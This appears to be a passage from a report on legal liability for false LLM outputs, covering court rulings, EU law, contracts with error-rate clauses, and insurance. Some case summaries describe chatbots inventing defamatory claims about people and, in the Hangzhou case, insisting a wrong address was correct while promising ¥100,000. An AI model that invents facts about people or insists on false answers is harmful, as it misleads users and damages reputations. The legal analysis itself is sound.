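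*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) reviews how regulators apply this principle to generative AI. The UK's data protection authority, which enforces a similar law, has consulted on how the principle applies to models' outputs. Sweden's authority treats the principle as a practical tool against hallucinations and mentions retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. These are steps an organisation can take, but none of them sets an acceptable error rate.

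The privacy group noyb has challenged AI companies, arguing that their systems give inaccurate information about people. Li and colleagues describe one case in which a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it invented a story that he had murdered his children.

The right to correction works better for stored records than for generated text. A benefits office can correct a summary in a claimant's file, but a chatbot's false story about someone may exist only in one conversation, and deleting that conversation does not change the model. If the model repeats the story every time, the person can demonstrate the problem and later check whether the company has fixed it. If the story appears in only 1% of runs, 100 clean answers would be weak evidence of a fix, because there would be a 37% chance of getting them even if nothing had changed.

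Li and colleagues also argue that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a system that is usually right may lead people to trust it and stop checking. Such a system can also mislead without stating anything false, for example by oversimplifying. A benefits summary might correctly say that a claimant can walk 200 metres but leave out that she can do so only on good days.

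Li and colleagues' argument is mostly conceptual, but an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* offers some support. An AI reviewer checked much less when its prompt gave a low error rate. Li and colleagues want systems to express uncertainty and help users judge the answers, while developers continue to improve accuracy. Their concern gives the benefits office a good reason to measure the errors that remain in caseworkers' decisions as well as those in the summaries. A supplier could declare the summariser's accuracy under Article 15 without measuring the decisions.

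## Court rulings, contracts and insurance

When an LLM's false answer harms someone, a court may have to decide whether the company behind the model must pay, correct the answer, or do neither. The few rulings so far differ, largely because of what the false statement was about, whether the reader had been warned, and whether the claimant wanted money or an order to stop. A buyer who wants more protection than the general law gives must negotiate it in a contract or insure against the loss.

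### Chatbots that describe their owner's business

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia.

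In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The adjudicator called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot. He also held that customers do not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

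The legal test was whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision mentions no evidence about testing. The chatbot may not have been an LLM, because the conversation happened almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The adjudicator's reasoning does not depend on the technology, so it would apply to an LLM too. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but failed to submit them, which left open whether a well-drafted disclaimer could have protected it.

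DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a similar ruling by an appeal court in Hamm, Germany. A chatbot on a cosmetic treatment company's website falsely described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court prohibited the claims and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed a further appeal. The law firm sees the two cases as signs that courts are effectively holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were. That description fits the outcomes better than it fits the test in *Moffatt*, under which an airline with good testing records could at least have argued that it was not liable.

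California addressed the third-party argument in a 2025 law, which stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or were only partly at fault.

Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, a retailer would probably lose if its assistant told a customer that the return period was 60 days when it was 30, and the customer reasonably relied on the answer.

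### General-purpose chatbots

Companies have done better when a general-purpose chatbot made a false statement about somebody else. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises a case from Georgia in the United States. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. After he tried repeatedly, it invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and the court dismissed the case on three grounds:

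- **Meaning:** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew.
- **Fault:** Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that it led the industry in reducing such errors.
- **Damage:** Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court as saying that under such a rule a developer, no matter how careful, "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all".

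The facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI because the only known recipient of the false statement was a sceptical journalist, who soon found the error. The media law blog Inforrm suggests that warnings may carry less weight as people trust AI more, and that the real test will come when false statements spread widely and do serious damage.

A Chinese court also required fault for liability. According to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions in June 2025 and received a wrong campus address. The chatbot then produced text insisting that the address was right, promising ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggesting a lawsuit at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, but the court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed.

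The court held that the promise of ¥100,000 did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as its provider's agent. It treated generative AI as a service rather than a product, so strict product liability did not apply and an error alone did not make the provider liable. Liang reports that Chinese courts have so far sided with providers that could show strong controls, prominent and repeated warnings, and reasonable technical measures such as retrieval. This approach closely matches China's interim measures on generative AI.

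The Hangzhou court did not enforce the chatbot's promise, whereas the Canadian tribunal awarded money to Moffatt, who had relied on a chatbot's description of a refund. The rulings are compatible because the tribunal treated the chatbot's statement as misleading information about the airline's own rules, not as a contract. The airline was in the best position to get those rules right.

A newer American case may test how far the reasoning in *Walters* extends. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's claim that Google's Bard chatbot had falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. The judge has not decided whether Google is liable. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says he learned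 this from the chatbot itself. The judge declined to reject this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its own design may be another hallucination, so this allegation will need better support at trial.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries Google displays above its search results. In January 2026, a search for the name of a German publisher's online shop together with the word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "yes". It linked the business to subscription traps and included advice not to pay unjustified demands. The first source it cited was a law firm's article about other companies, which did not mention the publisher.

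Lawyers for the publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the interim injunction the companies sought. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. A search engine is normally liable for other people's content only once it knows of a clear violation. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it organised the material in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It held Google responsible for the result because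 Google controlled the system.

German law did not require the companies to show that Google was at fault. For factual claims that seriously damaged their reputation, Google had to show that the claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The companies lost on two points because they had not shown that a less damaging claim, about working with a debt collector, was false, and because another statement did not appear in the overviews.

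Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a chance to discover an error does not usually remove liability for it, and that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The overview contained no notice that it might be unreliable, so the ruling does not settle whether a prominent warning would have helped Google.

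Google was set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), so another Munich court could still reject the theory. The regional court in Hamburg had taken a similar approach in September 2025, when it issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement by its Grok chatbot about the funding of Campact, a campaign group.

A Berlin court took a different approach on 1 June 2026. A perfume company objected to overviews that directed users to cheaper imitations of its scents. The court ruled that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising, since users would understand the text as a summary of other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the Munich and Berlin decisions as markedly different views of a search engine's role. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) finds them not necessarily contradictory.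 This seems the better reading, because links supported the statements in the Berlin case, whereas the Munich overview had invented a connection, and trademark law applies a different test from the law on reputation.

### Accuracy, care or correction

| Ruling | What the claimant wanted | What the court required | Effect of warnings or links | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt*, Canada | A partial refund | Reasonable care | A link to the correct rule did not help the airline | Air Canada had to pay |
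| *Walters*, Georgia | Damages for defamation | Reasonable care, or no knowing falsehood about a public figure | Warnings helped OpenAI | Dismissed |
| Hangzhou | Damages | Reasonable precautions | Clear warnings count in the provider's favour | Dismissed |
| Munich | An order to stop | An end to specific false statements, regardless of fault | No warning shown, and links did not help Google | Mostly granted |

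None of these courts required every output to be accurate. The Munich court came closest, because care was no defence, but its order covers only particular statements about two companies. If the publishers had claimed damages instead, German law would normally have required them to prove intent or negligence. A company with good safeguards could therefore lose a case like the one in Munich and win one like *Walters*, even if both courts agreed it had been careful.

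The Georgia court counted the journalist's ability to recognise an error as a reason not to treat the output as a statement of fact, while the public's ability to check the links made no difference to the Munich court. Even this contrast is limited, because the outputs also differed. ChatGPT's output to Riehl included a statement that it could not read the document, while the overview gave its readers a confident "yes".

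The Munich court also suggested that a company's duty to check might begin only when somebody complains. After a complaint, Google could not limit itself to checking for obvious violations and should have compared the overview with its sources. Grünecker thinks this may matter more to search companies than whose statement the overview was. A company can prepare for such a duty by staffing a complaints process.

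### Randomness as a defence

Run-to-run variation did not protect the company in any of these cases. OpenAI came closest to relying on it in *Walters*, where it suggested that its outputs could never really be considered fact because they are "probabilistic" (Knowing Machines, *Walters v. OpenAI*). This argument, if a court accepted it, would protect almost anything an LLM produced. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) reports that the judge dismissed the case on narrower grounds, relying on specific warnings and on expert evidence that Riehl had ignored them.

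The Munich court counted variation against Google. The company pointed out that the overviews change and that the disputed ones no longer appeared. A later version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. But the court said nobody could be sure the system would not produce the false statements again. Google had not promised to pay a penalty if it did, so the risk of repetition remained. A breach of the order can cost up to €250,000.

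Testing alone can't remove that risk. Even if the statements don't appear in 3,000 searches, the true rate could be just under one in 1,000, and at that rate 100,000 further searches would produce almost 100 violations. A conventional filter that switches off overviews for the publisher's name would be much safer.

Variation can also make it harder for a claimant to prove a case. Inforrm notes that different users may see different outputs, which makes it difficult to establish how many people read a false statement. This could decide a defamation case in England, where the claimant must show serious harm to reputation. The Munich publishers submitted saved copies of the overviews. It is best to save a damaging answer immediately, since a second search may not reproduce it.

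### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Unlike Hangzhou, the EU classifies software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, under its revised Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853). A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, and it cannot exclude this liability in its terms. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. If a country misses the deadline, people there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

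Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of non-professional data. A customer who misses a return deadline has lost only money and would need another legal basis, such as contract law. The Munich publishers could not have used the directive either, because it does not cover harm to a company's reputation.

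A defective product is one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is hard when the evidence is inside a supplier's system, so the directive provides some help:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
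- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Suppose a health assistant recommends ten times the correct dose of a medicine in one run out of 500, and a patient is injured. The patient probably can't reproduce the error, but the supplier's logs and test results could provide the missing evidence if the supplier discloses them. Once the AI Act's accuracy requirement applies, evidence that a high-risk assistant did not meet it might also help establish a defect.

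The supplier could still argue that the false dose was only information. The directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product, giving the content of e-books and media files as an example. A court would have to decide whether to accept that argument or treat the dose as a failure of the software that generated it. The case for software failure seems stronger for a product sold to give personal medical advice, but it is less clear for a general chatbot. Manufacturers can also usually escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but this defence looks unpromising because hallucination is so well documented.

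### Disclaimers and service levels

Providers' standard terms put much of the responsibility for accuracy on the user. In the terms at issue in *Walters*, which the American think tank AEI quotes, OpenAI told users not to treat output as "a sole source of truth" and to evaluate it for accuracy. Between OpenAI and its customer, such wording helps define what the customer bought. The output in *Walters* was about Walters, who had not agreed to the terms, so they mattered in his case only because they affected how a reader would understand the output.

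When a business builds a product on someone else's model, its customers may hold it responsible for what its chatbot tells them, as Moffatt did with Air Canada, while the model's supplier has promised it nothing about accuracy. The business could pass the supplier's warning on to its customers, but telling them to check answers against its policy is close to the argument that failed for Air Canada.

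Service-level agreements usually don't cover whether a model's answers are correct. They set measurable targets for a service, and for hosted software the usual target is availability. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A model can meet its targets for availability and response time while giving every customer the wrong deadline. The usual remedy for a missed target is a credit against future bills, which may be tiny compared with the losses from wrong answers.

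A business can negotiate stronger terms, such as a warranty that makes the supplier pay for errors even if the supplier took every reasonable precaution. The courts in Georgia and Hangzhou refused to impose this liability themselves. But a supplier that gives this warranty while relying on another company's model will usually bear the loss alone, because the terms for that model are unlikely to contain a matching warranty.

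### A clause promising an error rate

An error-rate promise for the retailer's assistant might look like this:

> 1. In each quarter, no more than 1% of Deadline Enquiries shall receive a wrong answer. An answer is wrong if it differs from the deadline in the Policy Table for that product and purchase date.
> 2. The Auditor shall draw 2,000 Deadline Enquiries at random from the quarter's complete log and mark them. The Supplier is in breach if more than 30 received a wrong answer or more than 100 received no answer.
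> 3. If more than 30 of the sampled enquiries received a wrong answer, the Supplier shall pay $15 for each wrong answer above the 1% limit in the whole quarter, with the number estimated from the sample.
> 4. The Supplier shall give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions or search software, and shall pass the same test before making the change.

One per cent of 2,000 is 20, but the clause allows 30 wrong answers because a random sample can contain more than its expected share by chance. The table shows how likely a system would be to breach this limit in a single quarter.

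| True error rate | Breach if more than 20 are wrong | Breach if more than 30 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 97% | 45% |
| 2% | over 99% | 94% |

Under the stricter limit, a supplier that exactly kept its promise would have about a 90% chance of at least one breach in a year. The looser limit protects the supplier but often fails to detect a rate of 1.5%. The parties can reduce this conflict by using a larger sample, but this requires more marking.

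Suppose the auditor finds 45 wrong answers in the sample, and the assistant handled 100,000 deadline enquiries that quarter. The estimated error rate is 2.25%, which is 1.25 percentage points above the limit, or 1,250 extra wrong answers. The supplier owes $18,750. Because of sampling error, the amount based on the true error rate could plausibly be between about $10,000 and $30,000, so the contract should state that the estimate is final.

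For a court to enforce the clause without first having to decide what it means, the parties must also settle the following points:

- **The right answer.** They need to name who maintains the policy table and what happens if it is ambiguous or wrong. If the retailer enters the wrong deadline, the supplier should not have to pay for repeating it.
- **The enquiries that count.** The definition should cover follow-up questions, other languages and customers who deliberately try to confuse the assistant. Otherwise, the supplier may try to exclude difficult conversations after seeing the results.
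- **The log.** Both parties need access to a complete record that neither can alter unnoticed. A missing conversation could be the one with the error.
- **The marking.** An auditor who wrongly fails 0.5% of correct answers adds about 10 errors to the sample, enough to take a compliant supplier from 20 to 30. A second person should check every answer marked wrong, and a smaller sample of those marked right.
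- **The payment.** The sum should bear a sensible relation to the retailer's interest in accurate answers, because English courts, for example, can refuse to enforce a payment that is out of all proportion to it. The contract should also state whether the retailer can claim further losses or end the agreement after repeated breaches.
- **Changes outside the supplier's control.** If the company that provides the underlying model withdraws it, the supplier may have to switch at short notice. The parties can suspend the promise while they test the replacement, or let the retailer leave.

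A court could apply such a clause without understanding how an LLM works, much as it would apply a limit on defective parts in a delivery. The parties would argue about the log, the sample and the marking, and there would be evidence of each.

### Insurance

It is becoming less certain that a business's existing insurance covers a chatbot's mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for some professional and management policies. In July 2026 Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions among insurers, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) includes insurers among those making businesses pay for answers that chatbots invent. The retailer should therefore check whether its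 policy excludes AI and whether it covers a customer's purely financial loss.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for poor AI performance. Munich Re has insured AI suppliers' performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The *Financial Times* reported that the policy would not pay out for a single mistake, but might if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy insures an error-rate guarantee, and it requires much of the same preparation as the retailer's clause because the insurer must know how accurate the system was at the start.

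Such cover is not evidence of a low error rate, because an insurer willing to take on the risk can charge a high premium or cap its payments.

Insurers also have to consider that many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 2% chance of a $20,000 claim in a year. It expects to pay $400,000. If the failures are independent, it will very rarely pay more than twice that. But if all the retailers depend on one model and their claims all come from the same bad update, the insurer has a 2% chance of paying $20 million in a year. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to cover a bad year, and will probably charge more or limit how many users of one model it covers.
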